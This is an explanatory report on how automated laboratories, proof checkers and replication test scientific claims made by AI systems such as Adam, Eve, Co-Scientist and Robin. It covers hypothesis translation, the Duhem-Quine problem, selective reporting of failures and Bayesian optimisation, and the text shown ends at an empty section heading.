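# Automated laboratories and replication as checks on scientific claims made by AI

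## Why claims made by AI need experiments, and what an automated laboratory is

In an automated laboratory, machines controlled by software carry out the physical steps of an experiment. Pharmaceutical companies brought such machines into biomedical research on a large scale to screen big libraries of compounds. Researchers have since connected them to algorithms that choose the experiments and, most recently, to AI scientists, which are AI systems that propose hypotheses, plan experiments or analyse results with little human direction.

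AI systems now propose hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them. A predicted material remains a guess until someone makes and measures it. *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), an essay from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), predicted that AI would supply a large number of promising materials and that physical testing would become the bottleneck. The severity of that bottleneck varies by field, with mathematics and medicine near opposite extremes.

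### Checking a proof and checking a drug

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which states that waves can focus very sharply only for short moments. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a version in the proof checker Lean the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

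Lean is a formal language for proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step follows the system's rules. In a September 2026 report on an earlier OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness. People can rely on this check without trusting the AI or even understanding the proof.

Lean leaves some work for people. It does not determine whether a result is important, as TechSpot noted about the same fluid-flow proof. It also checks only the formal statement that someone typed in, so a person has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) looked at the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI had released on 6 October. Of these, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed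 that the formal statements matched the originals. This gap is real but narrow, because reading a statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. People also have to understand the results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the announcement of the local smoothing proof, describes the manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

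Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein it blocks, and generative AI designed the molecule. McTiernan (2026) reported in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that, in an early trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and too short to establish whether the drug slows the disease. The next trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each of them for 52 weeks. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the first dose on 9 September.

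More computing power would not close this gap. The axioms, rules and steps that decide whether a proof is valid are all written down. But whether a molecule slows scarring depends on facts about human lungs that nobody has written down in full, so somebody has to give it to patients and measure what happens. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four co-authors, 2026) draws the same contrast. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes almost no effort and can often be done immediately, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

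### The verifiable domain, and why it matters for delegation

A verifier is any procedure that takes a claim and returns a verdict on it, such as the proof assistant Lean or a clinical trial. The verifiable domain is the set of questions whose answers people can check reliably, without much time or money, and without trusting whoever gave them. For an empirical claim, the verdict depends on a ground truth, which is the outcome against which people judge the claim. In this report, the ground truth is the result of a physical experiment or of a repeated analysis.

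A low hit rate is tolerable when checking is cheap. Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being true before the test (its prior probability), costs *g* to generate and *c* to check, and the check never errs. Each confirmed claim then costs (*g* + *c*)/*p* on average. If *p* = 0.1 and *g* is negligible, a confirmed claim costs ten cents when a check costs one cent, and $10,000 when a check costs $1,000. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that the company posed to its model, a yield of roughly 9%. That is an excellent yield in mathematics, where a failed attempt wastes only some computing time, but it would be harder to accept in a laboratory that had to spend a week on each of 4,000 attempts.

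The same reasoning applies to delegation, because someone who hands a decision to an AI system needs a way to find out if it was bad. Inside the verifiable domain, the verifier reveals bad decisions before anyone acts on them, and it works equally well whether the system is honest, careless or deceptive. Outside that domain, people have to rely on the system's track record or on their own reading of an argument they may not be able to follow. People can therefore delegate decisions sooner where they can detect errors easily and without trusting the AI.

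An advantage of physical experiments is that their results may be noisy but are not deliberately misleading. Ross King, who led the building of the first robot scientists, points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) that nature "is not an adversarial agent". Most empirical questions fall outside the verifiable domain mainly because each test takes time and money and its results can be ambiguous. Automated laboratories directly address the time and money. They can bring a question such as "does this gene affect growth in yeast?" much closer to the verifiable domain, but they help much less with "does this drug help patients after a year?".

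### The parts of an automated laboratory

Most automated laboratories in biology and chemistry are wet labs, where people or machines physically handle chemical or biological materials. In these labs, a liquid handler measures small volumes of fluid into the wells of a plastic plate, in some models 96 wells at once. Robot arms carry the plates between stations. An incubator keeps cells at a steady temperature, a centrifuge spins samples, and a plate reader sends light through each well and records how much the contents block. Scheduling software assigns plates to instruments and gathers the data. With this equipment, a laboratory can run an assay, a standard procedure that measures one property of a sample, hundreds or thousands of times.

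A planning algorithm, which chooses what to test, is the part that many automated laboratories lack. It marks the difference between automation and autonomy. An automated laboratory runs a fixed script, and a person reads the results and writes the next one. An autonomous laboratory uses the results to choose the next experiment. Engineers call this cycle of choosing an experiment, running it, reading the result and choosing again a closed loop. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, sort existing facilities into five overlapping kinds:

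| Kind of facility | What the machines do | Who chooses the next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Single automated instrument | One step, such as pipetting or imaging | A person |
| Robotic workcell | A fixed sequence of steps on several linked instruments | A person |
| Cloud laboratory | Experiments that users submit as code over the internet | The remote user |
| Biofoundry | Building and testing of engineered organisms | Usually a person, sometimes an algorithm |
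| Self-driving laboratory | The whole loop, including analysis | An algorithm, within a goal that people set |

An AI scientist without a robot of its own can get a hypothesis tested by using a cloud laboratory remotely.

Fox and Martens also rank autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, as does King, but the levels do not match. A laboratory that closes the loop within a question set by people is at level 4 for Fox and Martens and at level 3 for King, so "level 4" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. A laboratory at a higher level is not necessarily better. Fox and Martens think a well-run workcell may be more useful to a shared facility than a fragile self-driving prototype. Checking a specific claim often requires no autonomy. For example, a fixed script with good controls is enough to test whether compound X blocks enzyme Y. Autonomy is useful when there are too many candidates to test them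 all.

Robots also have trouble with problems that a technician handles easily. Fox and Martens list clogs, precipitates and contamination, and add that a system built for one objective seldom works on another without new engineering.

### From robot scientists to language models

Computer programs were used for scientific reasoning long before they did laboratory work. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from instrument data. Such programs depended on data that people supplied. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

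King's own group built Adam, which started work at the end of 2005 and became the first machine to find new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypothesis and experiment. (King has an obvious interest in that description, but Fox and Martens, who had no part in the project, give the same account.) Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew of certain enzymes that yeast must have, because the reactions they drive take place in the cell, but did not know which genes encode them. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how the system went about finding them:

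1. The software searched a logical model of yeast metabolism for enzymes without a gene.
2. For each one it looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis: this gene encodes that enzyme.
3. From the hypothesis and the model it derived a prediction about growth. If the gene does what the hypothesis states, then yeast without the gene should respond differently when a particular nutrient is added.
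4. The robots grew the altered yeast and normal yeast, each with and without the nutrient, in several replicates.
5. Plate readers tracked how cloudy each well became, which stands in for growth, and statistical software compared the growth curves and marked the hypothesis as confirmed or refuted.

People only had to supply yeast strains and consumables. An early version of the method chose experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying all the genes, as *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains.

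The 2011 paper *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 experiments and record more than 200,000 observations a day. A typical experiment ran for four days. The 1,000 experiments a day is a measure of throughput, the number of experiments completed (or here, started) per unit of time. Cycle time is the time from choosing an experiment to having a result that can inform the next choice, so for Adam it was typically at least four days. Adding robots would raise throughput but would not shorten this minimum, because the yeast would still need the same time to grow.

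Adam used this capacity to test 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and it confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers then checked three of those 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

The same group built Eve in 2009 to search for drugs. Sparkes and colleagues described a plan for Eve to screen a library of 14,400 compounds until enough of them looked active, retest those at several concentrations, and then use a statistical model of chemical structure to choose which compounds to try next. Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, used economic modelling to argue that this selective approach costs less than standard screening. They also reported that TNP-470, a compound developed against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of one of the malaria parasites. Researchers later used Eve to repeat published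 experiments.

In the years up to 2020, laboratory automation spread faster than automated reasoning. Chemists encoded multistep syntheses in a programming language so that another robot could repeat them. Biofoundries formed a global alliance, and commercial cloud laboratories began to sell experiments on demand. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* pointed out in 2019 that both kinds of facility follow a human operator's instructions, whereas Adam generated its own hypotheses.

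Language models have since taken over part of the operator's job. Coscientist, a 2023 system built on OpenAI's GPT-4, searched documentation, wrote code and controlled instruments to plan and run chemical reactions. The similarly named Co-Scientist and Robin each use several cooperating AI agents to propose biomedical hypotheses. King notes that neither has a fully automated physical loop, so people still do at least part of the laboratory work. These systems can also draw hypotheses from a whole literature, whereas Adam had one hand-built model of yeast, so they produce many more claims to check.

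### Repeating a result, and the path from claim to verdict

Three common kinds of repetition catch different errors. Computational reproduction means running the original data and code again to check whether they produce the reported numbers. For Adam, that would mean rerunning the analysis on the stored growth curves, which could expose a bug or a misreported figure but not a contaminated plate. Replication means testing the same claim with newly collected data, here by growing the yeast again. Testing robustness means checking whether a finding holds when materials, methods or conditions change, for example with another yeast strain or growth medium.

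Published papers use these words in different ways. King wants results "reproduced independently across laboratories", which is replication in the sense above. Fox and Martens use "reproducibility" for a benefit of writing protocols as code and keeping complete logs. These practices make a procedure easier to repeat, but they don't mean that anyone has repeated it. When a paper reports that a result was reproduced, it is worth checking whether anyone collected new data.

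A claim becomes a usable verdict in five steps: claim, test, measurement, repetition, and use of the verdict. For example, one of Adam's 20 hypotheses was that a yeast gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. To test this, the software predicted that yeast without the gene would respond unusually to 11 particular nutrients. Plate readers measured the yeast's growth, and the growth curves matched the prediction. The experiment included several replicates of each condition. Adam marked the hypothesis as confirmed, and the system was designed to use such verdicts to update its model of yeast metabolism.

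The verdict was probably a false positive, a test result that supports a false claim. YIL033C encodes part of a protein kinase, an enzyme that helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the growth pattern equally well. Sparkes and colleagues leave open the possibility that the gene does both jobs. Adam's model did not include regulation by kinases, so the software could not take the kinase explanation into account or design an experiment to tell the two apart. If that explanation is right, the difference in growth was real, and more replicates on the same robot would only have reproduced it. The weak point was how the claim was turned into a test. If such a verdict is added to the model, the next round of hypotheses will be based on it.

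## From an AI's hypothesis to a laboratory test

Adam's probable mistake about the gene YIL033C arose before the physical experiment began, when the software turned a claim about an enzyme into a prediction about growth. Every laboratory test depends on a similar translation, and each step makes the claim easier to test but omits part of it.

The group that built Adam has since connected language models to its robot Eve to study baker's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). A program that learns logical rules searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns among strains that each lack one gene. A statistical model then linked these patterns to amino acid levels that an earlier study had measured inside the strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, each connecting the level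 of one amino acid to a trait of the cell.

### Narrowing a claim until a robot can test it

One hypothesis was that the amino acid arginine helps yeast withstand lithium, which slows yeast growth. It came from the observation that strains with poor resistance to lithium tended to contain little arginine. The table shows how this hypothesis was tested in the laboratory.

| Step | In the lithium experiment | What the step leaves out |
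|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yeast in lithium will grow better with extra arginine | Cells that lack arginine, which the original pattern was about |
| Measurable quantity | Area under a curve of the culture's cloudiness over 20 hours | Whether cells died or only divided more slowly |
| Protocol | One reference strain in one simple medium, with 0.1 molar lithium chloride and two doses of arginine | Other strains, media and doses |
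| Controls | Lithium alone, arginine alone, and another amino acid (alanine) in place of arginine | Side effects that arginine has and alanine lacks, such as a shift in acidity |
| Decision rule | Arginine helps growth more in lithium than without it, with a p-value below 0.05 | Whether the benefit is large enough to matter to the cell |

The largest jump is from pattern to prediction. Across mutant strains, the data showed a correlation between low arginine and poor lithium tolerance. This could arise because low arginine weakens cells, because cells that tolerate lithium poorly use up their arginine, or because the missing genes affect both. The experiment tests only the first possibility, and in reverse, by giving extra arginine to cells that may already have had enough.

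Some projects need little of this narrowing because their goal is already a measurable quantity, such as the cost of making a protein in OpenAI's study with GPT-5. To test a claim about how a cell works, someone first has to choose what to measure.

To apply the decision rule, the software fits a model of growth:

log *G* = *a* + *bL* + *cA* + *dLA*

Here *G* is the area under the growth curve, *L* is 1 if the well contains lithium and 0 otherwise, and *A* is the concentration of arginine. The coefficient *b* measures the harm lithium does, and *c* measures the effect of arginine by itself. The hypothesis is that *d*, the extra effect of arginine when lithium is present, is positive. A separate term covers the wells with alanine. The software re-estimates the model on 5,000 random resamples of the data to get a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed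 one if the true *d* were zero.

OpenAI's GPT-4o handled the practical part of the translation. One agent explained the hypothesis and drafted several experimental plans, a second picked the best plan, and a third rewrote it in a machine-readable format. The software compared the result with the original hypothesis and had it regenerated up to three times if it failed a check. Still, the models had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions. They also sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong, in which case a robot would test the opposite of the claim.

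The rule for what counts as support has to be set before the data exist. Otherwise almost any result can pass as support, because somebody can choose whichever measure, dose or direction came out well. *Closing the Empirical Loop*, which reports a set of AI-run psychology studies with human participants, shows the benefit of committing early. The system had to register its hypotheses before it got access to the data, and the data often contradicted them. In one study, two of the five registered hypotheses received partial support and the other three received none.

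The Chalmers system fixed the direction of each effect in advance and ran the statistics automatically, but it left some room for judgment about what counts as a specific effect. Another of its hypotheses implied that extra arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast. Each additional millimole of arginine per litre reduced growth in caffeine by a further 19.0%, which would compound to about 65% at 5 millimoles. Alanine, the control, was not supposed to have this effect, but it reduced growth by 31.6% at 5 millimoles. Brunnsåker and colleagues counted the arginine effect as specific because it was larger. That is defensible, but their formal definition of a hypothesis includes an optional clause that the control should not produce the effect at all, and applying it would change the verdict. Their methods section gives no cut-off for how much smaller the control's effect must be.

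### What a failed test refutes

The lithium prediction failed, as arginine made little difference to growth. This does not automatically refute the hypothesis, for a reason that philosophers call the Duhem-Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised it for physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. A hypothesis *H* predicts an observation *O* only with the help of auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ: the reagent works, the instrument is calibrated, the cells are the right strain. The prediction has the form

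(*H* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₙ) → *O*

If *O* does not occur, at least one item inside the brackets is false, but logic alone does not reveal which.

Experimenters address this problem by checking the auxiliary assumptions separately. In the lithium experiment, lithium alone cut growth by 84.6%, so it inhibited the cells as intended. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, showed that arginine had risen inside the cells at the higher dose, so the supplement had reached its target. With both assumptions confirmed, the supplement's failure to help counts fairly heavily against the hypothesis, but it is not quite decisive, because 0.1 molar lithium may be so harsh that no nutrient could have helped.

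Compare the hypothesis that more glutamate inside the cell makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. The yeast that received glutamate grew better in the acid, which is the opposite of the prediction. But the mass spectrometer found no clear rise of glutamate inside the cells. The experiment therefore never created the condition that the hypothesis was about, and the hypothesis could still be true. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that the supplement failed to accumulate in three of their tests. (Their summary table marks one of the three, with glutamine, as a success on this point, while their text describes the rise as not significant.)

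A successful prediction can rest on a false assumption too. As predicted, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, but the level of glutamate in the cells again did not rise. Glutamate inside the cell is therefore very unlikely to have caused the effect on growth. The researchers suspect a substance that the cell makes from glutamate.

The Duhem-Quine problem also lets people protect a favourite idea by blaming a failed test on something else, such as a reagent. Researchers can guard against this by writing down their auxiliary assumptions before the experiment, along with a measurement that would expose each one if it were false. Brunnsåker and colleagues split every hypothesis into two parts: the supplement raises the level of a substance in the cell, and the higher level changes growth. They worked out the general form of this split by hand. They suggest that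 language models could do the same for other kinds of hypothesis, but they have not tested this.

### What happened when laboratories tested AI hypotheses

The Chalmers study is one of several in which laboratories have tested claims from AI. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose agents propose hypotheses and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) applied Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The Virtual Lab is a team of language-model agents with roles such as immunologist and critic. It redesigned nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind new variants of the coronavirus. *Phenotypic AI-based design of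 cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* describes a different kind of system, a generative model that designed molecules intended to kill one type of cell and spare another.

| Claims from AI | Tested | Confirmed | What counted as confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers system: nutrients and stress in yeast | 9 | 3 | Growth changed in the predicted direction, and the control differed |
| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs, first list | 5 | 3 | Drug inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish |
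| Co-Scientist: leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 | Drug inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish |
| Co-Scientist: drugs for liver scarring | 3 | 2 | Less scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Robin: drugs for macular degeneration, first round | 10 | At least 1 | Retinal cells engulfed more material |
| Virtual Lab: nanobodies | 92 | 2 | Strong binding |
| Generative model: cell-specific toxins | 45 | 18 | Selective killing, confirmed across several doses |

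The fractions don't provide a fair ranking of the systems. Showing that a molecule blocks cells in a dish is much easier than confirming a claim about why yeast tolerates an acid, and the systems' hypotheses reached the laboratory in very different ways.

People influenced Co-Scientist's results more than Robin's or those from Chalmers. For the first leukaemia list, oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked candidates, preferring drugs that act on several processes known to matter in the disease. Experts also made the final choice of the three drugs that had no earlier evidence and of the three liver hypotheses, so the success rates reflect both Co-Scientist's choices and theirs. Robin chose its own candidates and experiments and analysed the data, while people did the physical work. At Chalmers, the software selected the highest-weighted hypotheses, though only five of the 16 amino acids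 reached the experimental stage. People there prepared solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed every plan for safety. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) quotes the study's senior author, Ross King, calling human scientists "essential" for setting research priorities.

Whether a hypothesis counts as confirmed also depends on the rule for success. KIRA6 was the one success among Co-Scientist's three leukaemia drugs without earlier evidence. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the same effect in a line of non-cancerous blood cells took 180 nanomolar. But the other three leukaemia lines required 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. The margin was therefore small in the first of these, and in the other two the drug would harm the healthy cells first. If the rule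 had been "more toxic to leukaemia than to normal cells in most lines tested", KIRA6 would have been a borderline case at best. Gottweis and colleagues call the validation preliminary.

An earlier clinical trial had already tested binimetinib, the strongest drug on the first list, in patients with relapsed leukaemia, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment. The cell experiments confirmed that binimetinib acts on leukaemia cells, but they could not test the new part of the proposal, the choice of patients. According to Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento makes a similar point in a commentary on the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, that the confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Recombination can be valuable, but it probably also makes a hypothesis more likely to pass a laboratory test.

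Co-Scientist also suggested seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, they mostly worked better than expected from the single drugs, but in a second line the drugs reinforced each other in some combinations and interfered with each other in others. In another exercise, Co-Scientist proposed how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species, and its top-ranked answer matched a finding that a laboratory had made but not yet published. This is a good test of reasoning, and nobody could have tuned the answer to the literature. But the researchers picked a question whose answer they already knew, so the result gives no estimate of how often Co-Scientist is right about questions that are still open.

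#### Compared with what?

The success rate of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drug proposals needs a baseline, but Gottweis and colleagues report no laboratory comparison with drugs that oncologists chose unaided or drugs picked at random from the same list of about 2,300 approved drugs. They did compare Co-Scientist with other AI models on 11 research goals. Experts liked its proposals best and gave them an average novelty score of 3.64 out of 5, but these ratings measure how convincing the proposals were on paper.

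Of all the results in the table, those on cell-specific toxins give the best reason to think that the AI contributed something. The researchers knew how often an ordinary large-scale screen of compounds finds a molecule with the desired effect, and the AI designs had at least 14.9 times the odds. At least one compound worked in five of the seven design tasks. The team tested some close relatives of the designed molecules instead of the exact designs, and the more a molecule differed from its design, the less likely it was to work. This is further evidence that the designs mattered, because similarity to the design would have made no difference if the successes were due to luck.

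The baseline for the Virtual Lab is the set of nanobodies it started from. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes how the agents mutated four known nanobodies and scored the mutants with three protein-modelling programs. One mutant gained binding to two recent virus variants, and another gained binding to one of them. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, reports two strong binders among 92 designs. This 2% yield is much lower than three drugs out of five, but it is based on a complete list of designs, and two good binders may be enough for a project.

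Every test in the Chalmers experiments included a control amino acid, which the software chose because its model linked it to no effect. Yet in all seven of the first experiments, the control significantly changed how yeast grew under stress. In formic acid, alanine increased growth almost sixfold, far more than glutamate, the amino acid being tested. Apparently, giving yeast almost any amino acid changes its response to almost any stress. A significant effect is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis, and what matters most is whether the effect goes in the predicted direction. Of the nine hypotheses, six led to a clear effect on growth. Three of these effects went in the predicted direction and three went the other way, which is the average result expected by chance. These results provide no evidence that the method has predictive power, though six cases are too few to conclude that it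 has none.

The individual findings may still be correct and useful. The interaction between arginine and caffeine is plausible, since both act on the same growth-regulating system in yeast. It was also the only case in which the arginine level, the growth effect and the comparison with the control all matched the predictions. The experiment supports that claim much better than it supports the software's general ability to make good claims.

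#### Who repeated the results?

Neither Brunnsåker and colleagues nor Gottweis and colleagues report that another laboratory repeated their experiments. The yeast study had about ten replicates per condition and the leukaemia study had three independent runs, which guards against errors in a single well or on a single day but not against a problem that affects a whole laboratory. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* also reports that two of three drug types were active, but it is the full account of the same liver experiments, not a second set.

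Robin's results had a partial check. Its best candidate in the second round of tests was ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma. According to *put the lab in the loop*, Robin calculated that retinal cells engulfed 1.89 times as much material with ripasudil, and a human analysis of the data gave 1.75. This suggests that Robin made no gross error in its analysis, but both figures come from the same cells. Rodriques and colleagues added in May 2026 that they had also validated results in cells taken more directly from human retinas. This tests whether the results hold in cells from a different source, though FutureHouse was again checking its own claim.

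### Why a success means little without the failures

Two companies might each announce a drug candidate that their AI proposed and a laboratory confirmed. Say the first company tested 100 proposals from a system that is right 2% of the time, and the second tested three from a system that is right half the time. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, for the first company and 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, for the second. The second system is 25 times as reliable, but the announcements would look the same unless the companies also reported how many proposals failed.

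The system's record matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to trust its next proposal, because that record is the only evidence for proposals that haven't been tested. The confirmed drug has its own evidence and can go on to further tests whatever the system's record is.

Failures can disappear well before publication. An AI scientist discards most of its ideas in its own rankings, experts then remove the ones that look wrong to them, and the laboratory may drop an experiment that gives an unclear result. Each filter may be sensible, but if a paper reports only the final results, readers cannot tell how good the original ideas were. Robin's announcement, for example, reports ten candidates in the first round but not the size of the second set or how many failed. Zitnik and co-authors complain more broadly that the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back is "still often anecdotal".

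Small numbers are a problem even when the count is complete. For three successes in five tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. For 18 in 45 it runs from about 26% to 56%. The first result is compatible with an AI that is usually wrong and with one that is nearly always right. (These intervals also treat the tested claims as a random sample, which they were not if experts picked the most promising.)

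Unreported failures affect the AI's proposals as well as the reader's judgement. Scientists seldom publish negative results, and Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to them among Co-Scientist's limitations. Such a system can easily propose an idea that several laboratories have already tried without success. Loose wording can also hide failures that a paper does report. Gottweis and colleagues write in a figure caption that experiments "verified" all of the hypotheses, although their text describes four single drugs that did not show the hoped-for effect. They presumably meant that experiments had tested the hypotheses.

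The fix takes little work compared with the experiments. A group can publish the full ranked list before testing starts, state how it will choose from the list, and report every result. Testing some low-ranked proposals would also help, because if they succeed as often as the high-ranked ones, the ranking doesn't predict success. The Chalmers group does part of this by keeping failed hypotheses in its database, together with the queries to the language models, the protocols and the measurements.

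### Judging an experiment before it runs

An experiment can waste time because the laboratory cannot carry it out or because researchers would learn little from the result. The second fault is harder to see. An experiment is informative only when the competing hypotheses predict different outcomes. In most self-driving laboratories, a person checks for both faults before the robots start.

The Chalmers software already has a modest version of such a check. Before testing whether proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid, it searched its database and found that an earlier experiment had used this combination as a control. The old data showed no loss of resistance, so the system could give the hypothesis a lower priority without using a plate. This was a little hasty, because proline had not clearly risen inside the cells and the key auxiliary assumption was therefore again in doubt.

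Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, want an AI agent to take over the judgement entirely. In one example, cells in a small bioreactor produce an antibody. The agent would use the literature and expert knowledge to suggest promising ranges for temperature, acidity, oxygen and feeding, then rank the options using past results and remove any that the equipment cannot run. A second component would decide how to measure the outcome. For a metal part, a quick hardness test often predicts tensile strength well enough, so the agent would order the expensive strength test only when the prediction was uncertain. But hardness is a poor guide if the metal has hidden pores, so the agent also needs to recognise when its uncertainty estimate does not apply.

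Hur and Lee's paper is a proposal and reports no results. They plan to compare the agent with human-guided design, random search and standard optimisation, counting how many rounds each needs and how often it proposes something impossible. They also plan to measure whether the agent responds to feedback. This check matters because, in a 2025 experiment they cite, Gupta and colleagues gave language-model agents shuffled results in place of the true ones, and the agents frequently chose the same next experiments anyway. Such an agent seems to rely on prior knowledge and make no use of the laboratory data. Hur and Lee would pass all results through a separate statistical model, so that the effect of the data on the next choice can at least be measured.

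### Writing experiments as code

Many feasibility problems are mundane. A centrifuge running at 3,000 revolutions per minute produces about 1,000 times the force of gravity with a rotor radius of 10 centimetres, and about 2,000 times with a radius of 20. Some machines are set by speed and others by force, so an instruction that is correct in one laboratory can ruin the sample in another. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* warns that even minor errors in such settings can invalidate a result. Unless somebody notices the wrong setting, the spoiled result looks just like a refutation of the hypothesis.

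*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling this the way software engineers handle large computer systems. Laboratory robots usually follow scripts that list commands for particular machines. Under this proposal, a scientist or an AI agent instead writes a declarative specification, which describes the samples and measurements the experiment requires, and the software works out the commands. A compiler checks the specification against what the instruments can do, the safety rules and the current state of the laboratory, and rejects impossible or dangerous requests before anything moves. It then breaks the experiment into steps, a scheduler assigns them to machines, and the software keeps checking as the work proceeds. Instrument readings update the record of the laboratory's state, which the next experiment uses.

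A failed laboratory run can't always be restarted like a failed job in a data centre, because instruments drift out of calibration and a contaminated well or used-up reagent can't be recovered. This makes checks before a run more valuable, but also harder, since they depend on an accurate record of physical conditions. Yang and colleagues rebuilt an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan in this way and ran a real experiment on how well ions move through a battery fluid. Their work shows that the approach is feasible in one laboratory, but tests at several sites are still needed to show that the same code can run in different laboratories on different instruments.

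Code of this kind makes a protocol explicit, so fewer auxiliary assumptions could explain a failed test. But the compiler checks whether a laboratory can carry out an experiment, not whether the experiment tests the claim. It would have passed Adam's flawed experiment on YIL033C because the instructions were valid.

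## Choosing and running experiments in a closed loop

A laboratory usually has far more valid experiments to choose from than it has time to run. Eight ingredients at five possible concentrations each make 390,625 different mixtures, and a laboratory that tested 100 a day would need more than ten years to test them all. A self-driving laboratory therefore needs a rule for choosing the next experiment. Bayesian optimisation is the most widely adopted rule, according to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026).

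### How Bayesian optimisation works

Bayesian optimisation combines a statistical model with a scoring rule. The model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of each untried experiment and to estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. The scoring rule combines these two values into a single score, and the laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.

The usual model is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar mixtures give similar results, so its predictions are fairly certain near mixtures that the laboratory has already tested and less certain further away. A common scoring rule is expected improvement:

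EI = (*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), with *z* = (*μ* − *b*)/*σ*

Here *μ* is the predicted result for a candidate experiment, *σ* is the standard deviation of that prediction, and *b* is the best result so far. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below *z*, which equals the model's probability that the candidate will beat *b*. φ(*z*) is that curve's height at *z*. The score is the average amount by which the candidate should beat *b*, counting any failure to beat it as zero.

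For example, suppose the best mixture so far yields 1.00 gram of protein per litre, and the laboratory has to choose between two candidates:

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield *μ* | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Uncertainty *σ* | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| *z* | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Chance of beating the current best, Φ(*z*) | 84% | 40% |
| Height of the curve, φ(*z*) | 0.242 | 0.387 |
| Expected improvement | 0.054 | 0.115 |

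The laboratory runs mixture B because it could be much better than the current best, although it will probably be worse. Mixture A would almost certainly bring a small gain at most. If B then yields only 0.70, the model's predictions for similar mixtures become lower and less uncertain. The scores of those mixtures fall, so the laboratory may run A next. Over many rounds, the search tends to move from exploring unknown regions to refining the best ones.

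None of this requires knowledge of chemistry, except from the people who choose the ingredients and their allowed ranges. A language model can use such knowledge to choose experiments. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a small robotic system that mixes dyes to match a target spectrum. In six campaigns of 48 experiments each, the average error fell from more than 1 unit of optical density to about 0.01. When a language model replaced Bayesian optimisation in the same loop, it reached the target in fewer experiments. Dye mixing probably favours the language model, because it can draw on textbook physics about how dyes absorb light, which a standard optimiser has to learn from the data.

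Language models can also save people's time. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 hours across 160 experiments, compared with about one hour for an AI agent.

### Comparing self-driving laboratories with random search

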